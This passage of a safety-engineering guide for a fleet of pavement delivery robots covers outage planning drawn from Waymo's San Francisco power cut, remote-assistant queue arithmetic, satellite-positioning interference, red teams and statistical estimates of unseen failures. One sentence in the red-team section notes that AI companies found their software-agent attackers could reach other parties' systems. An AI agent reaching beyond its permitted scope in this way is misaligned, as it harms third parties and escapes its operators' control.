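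After removing each service on its own, the developer should remove groups of services that could fail from the same cause. A power cut, for example, can shut down the traffic lights, the mobile masts and the chargers at the depot. Finally, the developer should plan how the robots will restart, and in what order.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at about 1:09 pm and peaked roughly two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power, according to CBT News. Traffic lights went dark along major roads. 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, according to Waymo (2026), the company's filing with the state regulator of passenger services.

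Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, though, a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. On that Saturday its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But at about 5 pm requests rose far above the usual level, the assistants fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at junctions.

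SFMTA, the city's transport agency, described the effects on emergency services in its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) includes the text messages the mayor sent to Waymo's chief executive. The following sequence comes from these two sources and Waymo's filing.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
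| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power; emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests surge |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of stalled cars than at any other time |
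| 21 December | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still off |

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, but SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. SFCTA also refers to "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates the problem at dark signals.

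The city's records probably understate the disruption, because staff were busy with the emergency. They list 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Waymo's hotline for emergency services, another shared service, failed at the same time as the cars. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent most of the time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call.

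Outsiders still cannot say how much of the delay came from having too few assistants. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, points out that the company has not published the number of requests, the response times or the length of the stops. Smith suggests that a poor system for sorting requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, and a car at the back of a line cannot move until the one in front does, even if an assistant has answered its request. Lost connections may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut affected mobile networks, although Waymo does not mention this in its explanation.

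Waymo had an earlier warning about the hotline. On 8 June 2025, 195 days before the power cut, dispatchers called it five times during another emergency without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Waymo could not have learned about dark signals from that incident, but it could have predicted the surge of requests without any incident, by multiplying the number of cars by the number of dark signals each would meet in an hour and the share of those signals that would prompt a request.

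Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and can now mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The company also told the city that it now deals with the most urgent problems first, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that it promised to keep a line open during large events. These are sensible responses to the causes Waymo identified, but its filing gives no test results for them.

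### Five assistants and 200 robots

On a normal day, each of the example fleet's robots asks for help 0.5 times an hour, which makes 100 requests an hour across the fleet. Each request takes an assistant one minute, so five assistants can answer 300 an hour, three times the normal demand. This staffing is realistic. The fleet has one assistant for every 40 robots, and Waymo had about 70 on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars.

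Now suppose a power cut darkens the traffic lights, and each moving robot asks for help six times an hour. If all 200 kept moving, they would send 1,200 requests an hour, four times what the assistants can answer. A robot that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests, however, so the queue stops growing at some point. That point follows in three steps:

1. If M robots are moving, 6M robots stop every hour to ask for help.
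2. The assistants get 300 robots moving again every hour, so the flow balances when 6M = 300, which gives M = 50. The other 150 robots are stopped.
3. At 300 an hour, 150 robots take half an hour to pass through the queue, so each stop lasts about 30 minutes.

A typical robot would therefore travel for ten minutes and then wait at a crossing for 30. The queue also builds quickly. If all the robots are moving when the lights fail, the number still moving after t hours is about 50 + 150e^(−6t), so about 95 robots have stopped after ten minutes and 130 after 20.

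This is hard to see in ordinary records. The assistants can keep up until each robot requests help 1.5 times an hour, three times the normal rate. Above that rate, the queue grows into the dozens. The result also depends on how long each answer takes. If poor video doubled that time to two minutes, only 25 robots would be moving, and each stop would last 70 minutes.

### More assistants, fewer requests or fewer robots

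The table compares the remedies once the flow has settled, with one minute for each answer.

| Remedy | Robots moving | Stopped for help | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 150 | 30 minutes |
| Ten assistants | 100 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| Twenty assistants | About 180 | About 20 | Under 2 minutes |
| Two requests an hour from each moving robot | 150 | 50 | 10 minutes |
| One request an hour from each moving robot | About 197 | About 3 | Under 2 minutes |
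| Parking 160 robots at the start | About 36 | About 4 | Under 2 minutes |

Each additional assistant gets about ten more robots moving, so the developer would need roughly four times its normal staff. Paying 15 people to wait for a rare power cut is expensive, and if they were called in instead, the queue would form before they arrived. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that backup remote operations should be compulsory. A backup control room in another city would help most if the main one lost power, but it would not help if the robots lost their data link.

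Reducing the number of requests is cheaper and more effective, and Waymo chose this remedy for dark traffic signals. But a robot sends a request because its own information is not good enough, and a rule that lets it cross anyway may avoid a long wait but cause a collision. During a power cut, the developer could let the robots cross 30 km/h streets without asking and keep them off faster roads, where the cameras' range is too short.

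Parking most of the fleet leaves slightly fewer robots moving than doing nothing would, but the other 160 stand against a wall instead of at a crossing. The developer has to park them early. If it waits ten minutes before parking every robot that can still move, the assistants need another 19 minutes to free the 95 that have already stopped. If it waits 20 minutes, they need another 26. Each robot must also carry a list of parking places that it can reach without crossing a road or asking for help.

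Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. It did so about 55 minutes after the surge began. Most cars were getting through, however, and stopping earlier would have taken away rides that people needed on an evening when public transport was disrupted. For a parcel service, a false alarm would mainly delay parcels, so the fleet's developer can use a sensitive trigger, such as ten robots reporting dark traffic lights within five minutes. Waymo has become more willing to stop in advance. In November 2026 it paused all service in San Francisco ahead of storms, after its cars had added to traffic jams during floods the week before (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026).

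### Interference with satellite positioning

A satellite receiver's failure can be harder to notice than a dark traffic light, because the receiver can go on reporting positions that are wrong. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, while spoofing imitates them and gives every receiver in the area a false position. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, interference disrupted the positions of nearly 1,000 ships a day in and around the Strait of Hormuz, according to the ship-tracking company Windward. Ships broadcast their satellite positions to one another, so even a crew with a working receiver could see other ships in the wrong place on its screen.

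On 17 June two oil tankers, the *Front Eagle* and the *Adalynn*, collided near the strait and caught fire. The United Arab Emirates' energy ministry said that early information pointed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. The interference may or may not have contributed to that misjudgement. Most of the ships affected by the interference carried on safely, presumably because their crews could also navigate by radar and by sight.

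A pavement robot needs a way to check its satellite position. It can count the turns of its wheels and compare its camera images with a stored map, and if these disagree with the satellite position by more than a few metres, it should ignore the satellites. Otherwise it might calculate that it is on the pavement when it is in the road. The cloud service needs a similar check, because a false position shared by 50 robots could make it send all of them down the wrong street. The developer can test for loss of signal by switching off the receivers, and for false positions by feeding them to the robots in software, without transmitting anything.

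### Starting again, and testing the plan

Recovery can overload the same people a second time. If an assistant must check each robot once before it sets off, restarting all 200 together creates a 40-minute queue. It would be better to free the robots blocking crossings first, then release the rest in groups. Waymo brought its cars back to its depots in waves, but some of its facilities had also lost power, and one widely shared video showed cars stuck outside a depot. The fleet's plan therefore needs places where robots can wait for hours without charging.

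San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and to make companies test them in exercises with the city. So far the state has mostly reviewed documents. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked Waymo in May for its procedures for major disruptions, received a description of them and approved its expansion in August. San Diego's public transport operator had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the power cut. The staff replied that safe operation on the road was a matter for the DMV.

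The fleet's developer could test its plan in one night by sending out 40 robots with a single assistant, setting the robots to treat every traffic light as dark, and having a member of staff walk beside each one. With no remedy in place, the calculation predicts that about 28 robots will be standing still after half an hour. If the true number is much higher, the developer has probably underestimated how long an answer takes or how often the robots request help. It could then repeat the test with early parking switched on.

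## Searching for risks nobody has listed

The example fleet's outage plan starts from a list of shared services, and its hazard analysis starts from a list of losses and a control diagram. None of these will include a risk that nobody has thought of. Under ISO 21448, carmakers are expected to search for such unknown scenarios. The fleet's developer can search by watching for trouble elsewhere, asking people to imagine failures, paying outsiders to cause them, or running the robots and seeing what happens. It also needs to estimate how much it still has not seen.

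### Watching for trouble elsewhere

Horizon scanning is a regular search outside the organisation for early signs of new risks. The team chooses its sources, logs each sign with a date, notes which of its own assumptions the sign casts doubt on, and assigns someone to investigate the serious ones. For the fleet, the sources might include recalls of driverless cars, research on cameras, the city's notices of street works, and complaints from wheelchair users in other cities with delivery robots. Waymo's recalls over construction zones, for example, should prompt the team to ask what a robot does when a crew moves its cones onto the pavement. The team should include an engineer who knows the assumptions, someone from operations, and an outsider with no reason to dismiss a sign as irrelevant.

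Governments do this on a larger scale. According to the OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks*, Ireland combines horizon scanning with public consultation every year. Korea sorts emerging risks by how uncertain they are, and its selection committee meets twice a year. The OECD concludes from case studies and interviews that horizon scanning has proved valuable for detecting early warnings, but it doesn't count how many warnings turned out to be right.

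A developer can count its own hits and false alarms if it keeps a record of the signs it rejected. Suppose the fleet's team logs 300 signs in a year, investigates 30 and changes the design three times (all figures for the fleet are invented). Five new kinds of problem occur in service that year, and two of them were in the log. The hit rate is 40%, which is probably too low because the five exclude any problem that the scan prevented. Of the 30 investigations, 27 were false alarms. If each took half a day, together they took less than three working weeks, which is worthwhile if one of the three changes prevented an injury. The team has to decide beforehand what counts as a match, because with hindsight almost any problem will resemble something in a list of 300.

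### Imagining the failure

In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has already failed and explains why. The American psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. The leader might announce that the city has banned the robots a year after launch. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons, then the team members take turns reading out one reason each until they have covered them all. The team groups the reasons and turns the most serious into questions that someone can test.

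Having people write their reasons individually stops them from simply agreeing with the manager, and the exercise makes doubt part of their job. It works only if the right people take part. For example, a room full of camera engineers would probably not think of two reasons that other people might give: a remote assistant might write that teenagers learned to steer the robots by standing in their way, and a blind resident might write that the robots were too quiet to hear.

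Some experimental evidence supports the idea. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in 1989 that people gave more reasons for an event when they were told it had definitely happened than when it was only possible. But the additional reasons were not necessarily correct, so this result does not measure how accurately people identify risks.

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws lessons from a review of Britain's national risk assessment, describes a related exercise called grim storytelling. Participants work through an unfolding situation in which every option ends badly, then discuss what they could have done differently. For example, a remote assistant might have to choose between leaving a robot on a level crossing and moving it while the video is frozen. The sessions are short and regular because they also train people to decide with incomplete information.

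The Royal Academy of Engineering points out two limits of such scenarios. People usually ignore likelihood while inventing them, to encourage exploration, and a detailed scenario will almost never occur exactly as imagined. The second limit makes it hard to count how many scenarios came true. If the team imagined a robot blocking an ambulance and a robot later blocks a fire engine, most people would say the scenario came true, but many cases will be less clear.

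Expert elicitation is more useful when the team needs a number. The facilitator asks a question with a checkable answer, such as how many guide dogs a robot will meet in 1,000 km. Each expert privately gives a low, middle and high estimate, choosing the low and high so that the true answer should fall between them nine times out of ten. The experts then compare their reasons and revise their estimates, and the facilitator combines the results. The group should include people with different experience, such as a dog trainer and a roboticist.

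The facilitator can measure each expert's accuracy by adding ten questions whose answers are already known. An expert whose ranges contain the truth only five times is overconfident and should get less weight. This method answers only questions that somebody has asked, but the facilitator can reduce this problem by also asking what each expert would be most surprised to see in the first month.

### Paying people to break the system

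A red team is an independent group that challenges an organisation's plans and assumptions, here by trying to make the robots fail. The developer gives the team a harmful outcome to cause, such as a robot stopping in the path of a car, and they agree which methods are allowed and who can stop the test. The testers study the system, attack it and record each step so that engineers can reproduce the attack. Once the engineers have fixed the fault, the testers try again.

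The team needs people who can break into computers and people who know what happens on the streets, because some attacks, such as putting a cardboard box over the cameras, don't require a computer. None of them should report to the manager responsible for the launch date. If the developer uses software agents as attackers, it must also make sure they cannot reach anyone else's systems. The AI companies discovered this need in the summer of 2026.

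To estimate the hit rate, someone outside the team can plant ten flaws in a test version. If the testers find six of these and 12 real flaws, a rough estimate is 12 / 0.6 = 20 real flaws, with eight still hidden. The true number is probably higher, because the planted flaws are ones the developer could imagine, and real flaws may be harder to find. The number of reports that engineers cannot reproduce is a rough count of false alarms. Developers can continue the search after release by rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

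### A golf cart in the laboratory

Bloomfield and colleagues tested the TIGARS golf cart in two artificial settings early in its development. One was a full simulation of the cart and road. In the other, the real cart ran on rollers in a laboratory while the team placed printed panels of cars or people in front of it. Three problems appeared in the laboratory but not in the full simulation.

| Problem | What happened | What it probably means on a road |
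|---|---|---|
| The cart rarely detected vehicles | The software often labelled a printed car with white space around it as a "bed" | Partly a false alarm, since real cars have no white border |
| It could not speed up again after braking | One brake instruction forced a complete stop, even if the way was clear | A real design fault |
| It missed obstacles in the camera's blind spot | The laser sensor failed to detect them or misjudged their distance | A serious gap, because the laser sensor was the safety check for that area |

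The team blamed off-the-shelf equipment that did not behave as the engineers had assumed, not the control algorithm that the simulation was mainly meant to test. Engineers can simulate only the behaviour they know about, so they are unlikely to discover in a simulator that a sensor works differently from its description.

The simulation had defects of its own. The simulated laser sensor was so slow that the team used only its readings within 15 degrees of straight ahead. The computer needed about a minute to process 57 seconds of driving, so delays built up, and the timing varied from run to run. After a software change, the engineers could not be sure whether a different result came from the change or from the simulator.

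The laboratory also introduced errors, because the team had reduced the cart's speeds and distances to fit the room, and the cart's sensors were less accurate at close range. A test track would help to show which of the problems were real, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that realistic surroundings are expensive. They still consider a good simulator worthwhile.

A developer checking a simulator against the road should compare the kinds of failure as well as their rates. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give an illustrative case with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.3%). They calculate an 83% chance that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, below the 95% they require. They also warn that even a simulator with a matching failure rate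 may produce very different failures from those on the road.

### Random tests and chosen tests

Testers can sample situations in proportion to how often they occur in service, or divide them into kinds and test each kind. Most companies prefer the second approach because random driving takes a long time to produce dangerous situations. Zhao and colleagues show that neither approach always results in the safer vehicle. The table applies their reasoning to 1,000 test crossings by the fleet's robots. The testers either choose the crossings at random or divide them equally among 20 kinds.

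| Fault | Chance that random tests find it | Chance that equal tests find it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot fails at 10% of crossings on wet cobbles, which are 0.1% of all crossings | 10% | 99% |
| The robot fails at 0.5% of plain crossings, which are 80% of all crossings | 98% | 22% |

The fault on plain crossings would cause 40 times as many failures in service as the one on cobbles. The number of faults testers find is therefore a poor measure of how much safer they have made the robot. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. A rare fault may still deserve attention if it could kill someone. The developer needs both kinds of test but should keep the random tests separate, because they give the simplest estimate of how often the robots will fail in service.

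### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose the robots make n independent crossings without a collision, and each crossing has the same probability p of one. The 95% upper bound on p follows in three steps:

1. The probability of n crossings without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The bound is the value of p that reduces this probability to 5%, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

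This is the rule of three, and it is also why the fleet needs three million injury-free kilometres to support a rate below one injury per million kilometres. After 600 crossings without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is one in 200. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were higher than one in 200, 600 crossings without a collision would happen less than 5% of the time.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

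Even a much safer car would probably fail this test. If its true death rate were half that of human drivers, we would expect 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, and the chance of none would be e^(−1.5), or 22%. After one death, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the required distance to 435 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered a little over 60% of the original 275 million miles, using many different versions of the software. Kalra and Paddock, quoted by Bloomfield and colleagues, concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

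Developers can make stronger safety claims from fewer miles of driving by adding earlier evidence, such as results from a similar vehicle. Zhao and colleagues describe Bayesian methods for doing this, but the results are only as reliable as the developer's account of what it already knew.

The exposures also have to be independent. If a camera takes ten pictures of the same parked van in one second, they count as only one chance to miss it. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns laser-based detection for cars, therefore counts independent recorded sequences and calculates the minimum number needed for each condition before recording starts.

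### The chance that the next stop is a new kind

The rule of three applies to an event that someone has already named, such as a collision. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, covers events that nobody has named. It estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events seen.

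Suppose ten of the fleet's robots run a pilot for 40 days and make 400 unplanned stops. The engineers sort the stops by cause and find 24 causes that occurred only once, such as a marching band. Dividing 24 by 400 gives an estimated chance of about 6% that the next unplanned stop will have a cause they have never seen.

The reason can be shown with one kind of stop that has probability p. The chance that it is absent from the first n stops and appears in the next is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n + 1 stops is (n + 1) times as large, because it could appear at any position. Summed over all kinds, the expected number seen exactly once in n + 1 stops, divided by n + 1, equals the chance that the last of those stops is of a new kind. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, gives this identity. Using 400 stops instead of 401 makes almost no difference.

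An extension, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new kinds will turn up. The pilot robots made one unplanned stop each per day, so the full fleet would make 200 on its first day, half as many as in the whole pilot. Suppose that ten kinds occurred twice in the pilot and four occurred three times. The estimate for the first day is then 0.5 × 24 − 0.5² × 10 + 0.5³ × 4, or 10, leaving out small later terms, so the remote assistants should expect about ten new kinds of stop that day. The estimate becomes unreliable beyond the next 400 stops, which is two days of full service.

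The 6% is uncertain. *NOVA* (2026) repeats the standard result that the guaranteed limit on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. For 400 stops, 1/√n is five percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate. Smaller samples give less reliable estimates. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model answered one question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which occurred once, so the estimate was 20%, close to the assumed true value of 21%. If two of those three answers had happened to share a meaning, the estimate would have dropped to 7%.

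The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the engineers grouped stops for prams, bins and market stalls as "obstacle", they might reduce the number of kinds seen only once from 24 to eight, and the estimate to 2%, without making the robots any safer. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measured the opposite effect in data from wearable sensors. Dividing 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 kinds and raised the share of the data in kinds with few examples. With an even finer division, about 95% of the data was in kinds with fewer than five examples. They found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions and took the agreement as a sign that the problem is general. The agreement seems more likely to reflect how finely they divided the data, since most detailed diagnosis codes will have only a few of the 275 admissions.

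The developer should therefore define the kinds of stop before counting, and a manager who wants to launch should not be able to merge them afterwards. A practical rule is that two stops are of the same kind if the same repair would prevent both. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests similarly that a failure is new if no existing repair would deal with it.

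Their paper mainly addresses when to stop testing. A developer that checks the estimate every evening and launches the first time it falls below a target will tend to launch too early, because the estimate fluctuates. Li and colleagues construct an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. They tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of software agents writing code, with 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. That chance was at most about 21% to begin with, because only about a fifth of the sessions were candidates for failure.

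They also tested whether a cheaper, less reliable way of labelling failures would help. One method reduced the number of sessions that needed a reliable label to 896, but required 8,943 sessions in total. Another needed 3,297 reliable labels, more than were needed with reliable labels alone. The first method would suit a developer whose robots are cheap to run but whose engineers have little time to review stops.

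### Estimates for driving scenarios

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, asked how much data is enough to cover every category of motorway scenario. They used software to group three-second scenes from drone recordings of German traffic into categories. They then added an imaginary unseen category and simulated random draws until every category had appeared. The table shows how many scenarios they needed for a 95% chance of drawing every category, with the rule of three added for comparison.

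| Categories | Unseen category occurs 1 in 1,000 times | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |
| Rule of three | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

When the unseen category is much rarer than the known ones, the simulation gives nearly the same answer as the rule of three. The large jump from 64 to 128 categories probably comes from very rare known categories. If a category has only one example among the 9,841 training scenarios, it would take about 30,000 draws to be fairly sure of seeing it again. The data were enough to rule out an unseen category as common as one in 1,000 with 64 categories, but not with 128.

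Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that moving one lane left, moving one lane right and staying in lane were about equally common. This changes how rare every category appears, so these figures do not show frequencies on real roads. The software also had data only on the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so it could not have created a category for construction workers behind cones, however many hours of traffic it processed.

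Another approach measures coverage directly. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues. The first is how much of the operating conditions the recorded scenarios cover, and the second is how much of the driving data fits the defined categories. The second could reveal driving that belongs to no category. Roßberg and colleagues object that de Gelder's approach relies on labels chosen by experts and cannot detect scenarios outside them. Their own software has a similar weakness, because it assigns every scene to the nearest category even when the fit is poor.

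Carmakers also need to convert these counts into risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) derives a target for road tests from the risk a developer has accepted, including the risk from unknown scenarios. *CUBICS* (2026) cites a survey that found many methods still struggle with unknown scenarios and conditions that change over time.

### A new city, an update and an attacker

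The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that the future will resemble the test and that each event is independent of the others. If a network fault stops the pilot robots 200 times in one afternoon, the Good–Turing estimate falls from 24/400 to 24/600, or from 6% to 4%, though the engineers have learned about only one fault. They should count the 200 stops as a single event.

When the fleet moves to a new city, the developer can correct for differences it can measure. Suppose 10% of the pilot's stops happened in rain and the developer expects 40% in the new city. Each rainy stop then gets a weight of 4, and each dry stop a weight of ⅔. If nine of the 24 single kinds occurred in rain, the estimate becomes (9 × 4 + 15 × ⅔)/400, or 11.5%. Li and colleagues use this kind of weighting in their bound, and require the ratio between the two sets of conditions to be known and limited.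 Weighting can't help if the new city has trams and the old one had none, because the pilot recorded no stops near trams.

A software update can change the robots themselves. Zhao and colleagues note that the usual assumption of a constant failure rate may not hold after an update or a change in the surroundings. In the strictest view, n resets to zero each time. The full fleet covers 3,000 km a day, so with an update every two weeks, each version would cover 42,000 km. If nobody is injured in that distance, the upper bound on the injury rate is one per 14,000 km, far above the target of one per million km.

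That is too strict for an update that only changes how the parcel lid locks. But the developer needs to explain why the older kilometres still count, and such an argument could be wrong. Waymo, for example, traced its cars' trouble with school buses to a change in how they predicted traffic. Li and colleagues can give a guarantee only because, in their setting, the chance of a new failure never rises as testing goes on. They call the problem "hopeless" if that chance can change arbitrarily between tests.

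An attacker breaks the assumption on purpose. Suppose a robot freezes when a reflective sign is at a particular angle to a shop window, which happens by chance once in 100,000 crossings. The pilot would almost certainly miss this, and the risk would be negligible in both estimates. But someone who discovers it can carry a sign to the level crossing and stop a robot on the rails on the first attempt. The developer therefore has to ask how much effort it would take to find and use such a weakness, which can't be worked out from a clean driving record.

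## Turning findings into design changes and limits on release

Suppose the fleet's developer learns that a reflective sign can make a robot stop on a level crossing. If the robot is still being designed, the developer can add a second kind of sensor that reflections do not affect. If 200 robots are already in service, it will probably send out an update that keeps them away from the railway. Either change prevents the accident, but the update also ends deliveries to everyone on the far side of the tracks.

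### What a software update can still repair

The table compares what the developer can change at each point (all figures for the fleet are invented).

| Part of the design | While the robot is a drawing | By update, once 200 robots exist |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and computer | Buy cameras that detect cars 80 m away and a computer with spare capacity | Keep the robots off 50 km/h roads |
| Networks inside the robot | Separate the motors and brakes from the radio and the parcel lid | Filter messages on the shared network |
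| Safe stopping | Add a small second computer and battery that can bring the robot to the kerb if the main ones fail | Choose better stopping places, which the robot can reach only while its main computer works |
| Authority to command | Put a different key in a protected chip in each robot | Change passwords, delete fleet-wide commands and require a second administrator |

Most of these updates either reduce the service or depend on the part that is in doubt. A message filter, for example, is little use on a computer that an intruder controls. Better detection software may also need more computing power than the robot has. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert at each of nine companies that develop or test driverless vehicles. One expert explained that a trained model may behave differently after engineers convert it to run on a vehicle's limited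 computer. Companies respond by compressing the model and repeating their simulation tests. A developer that buys spare computing capacity at the start will have more ways to fix problems later.

Some limits only become apparent when real parts are tested. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for catching space debris. The arm seemed to meet its requirements in simulation, but tests on a physical version revealed the limits of the hardware. The fleet's developer can reduce this risk by testing one camera before ordering the rest. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that if a purchased part falls short, the designer may have to add other components and divide the safety requirements among them again. These changes are much easier to make while there is still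 room in the casing.

### Remove, limit, detect, warn

Under the international standard ISO 12100, designers of machinery should first make the design itself safe, then add guards and other protective devices, and use warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains. Designers of autonomous systems can usefully divide these steps into four options: remove the hazard, limit it, detect it or warn people about it.

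The developer could remove the hazard of fast traffic from the fleet's road crossings by choosing routes without 50 km/h roads, or limit it by having the robots cross those roads only at traffic lights. It could also use detection, where the robot looks for vehicles and waits, or a warning, such as a flashing light on a mast.

The options are in this order because each one needs more things to go right than the one before. A route without fast roads still protects people when the cameras and the data link have failed. Detection needs a working sensor and enough time to react, and a warning needs a driver who sees it, understands it and brakes. Suppose a robot without protection would pull out in front of a car 100 times a year. Detection that works 95% of the time leaves five cases. If a flashing light makes half of the drivers brake in time, two or three remain, but only if the two protections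 fail independently, and they may not, because low sun can blind the driver and the robot's cameras at the same time.

Limits can also apply only when something has gone wrong. Hawkins and colleagues call this a reduced operating domain. In their example, a driverless shuttle that loses its long-range sensors continues at low speed so it can still take its passengers to a safe place. Similarly, a pavement robot with one failed camera might travel at 3 km/h and not cross any roads.

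The order is only a default, because removing one hazard can create another. If the routes avoid all fast roads, every robot may use the same narrow pavement and get in the way of people with walking frames. The developer therefore has to repeat the hazard analysis on the changed design.

### Whether late fixes cost many times more

Engineers often justify early analysis by saying that a late fix costs 30 or 100 times as much as an early one. Bliss and colleagues repeat a factor of 30 from a 2002 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced nearly every citation for such claims to the software engineer Barry Boehm. He reported the effect in 1976 and described it in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), using data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. In the larger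 projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold even before delivery. Boehm also had data suggesting that the cost rose less steeply in small projects.

Much of the later evidence for the effect is weak. A 2004 NASA paper listed nine sources for it, but Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's book used real data from multiple projects. Several of the others were made-up examples. At workshops, engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects but did not provide the underlying figures.

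Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The teams had logged their time in minutes and recorded the stages at which each error arose and was removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of errors it removed.

| Where the error arose | Median minutes in the first review | Median minutes in system testing |
|---|---|---|
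| Requirements | 13 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 13 |

Only one increase was statistically significant. Errors from the planning stage took 24 minutes to remove during the first tests of the code, compared with eight in a requirements review.

Fixes may still take somewhat longer when errors are found later. The times varied so widely that the statistical tests could have missed a real doubling, and the slowest tenth of requirements errors took at least 126 minutes in system testing, three times the figure for the first review. But a hundredfold increase would have been obvious. The method also tends to exaggerate the time taken by errors found in slow tests, so it was more likely to overstate an increase than to hide it.

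The result may not apply to a robot, however. The data end before delivery, so they include no recalls. The median project had six people and lasted 61 days, and only two projects were listed as embedded systems (software built into a device). All the teams used a process designed to remove errors early. Menzies and colleagues accept that late fixes may cost much more in high-assurance software or complex architectures, and suggest that bad early decisions about a system like an aircraft carrier may be too expensive to reverse. Certification or safety rules don't always make late fixes much more expensive, though. In a safety-critical missile defence system with a million lines of code, the cost of fixes rose slowly, which Boehm attributed to the early removal of architectural risks.

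Hardware is different because someone has to replace it in every unit. Suppose a camera with a longer range adds €300 to the cost of each robot at the design stage, or €60,000 for a fleet of 200. After production, the change costs €1,200 per robot for the new camera, a new housing and labour, plus €150,000 to repeat the safety tests. The total is €390,000, or 6.5 times as much. For a pilot of ten robots, the same change would cost €3,000 early and €162,000 late, a factor of 54. Because the factor varies so much with fleet size, a single multiplier is a poor guide to the cost of late changes. The developer should estimate the cost of reversing each decision and first analyse those that would be most expensive to reverse.

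Certification can also delay a simple software change. An engineer might correct a braking rule in ten minutes, but if the rule is part of the safety argument, the company may need weeks to repeat the tests and have an assessor review them.

### Releasing the robots in stages

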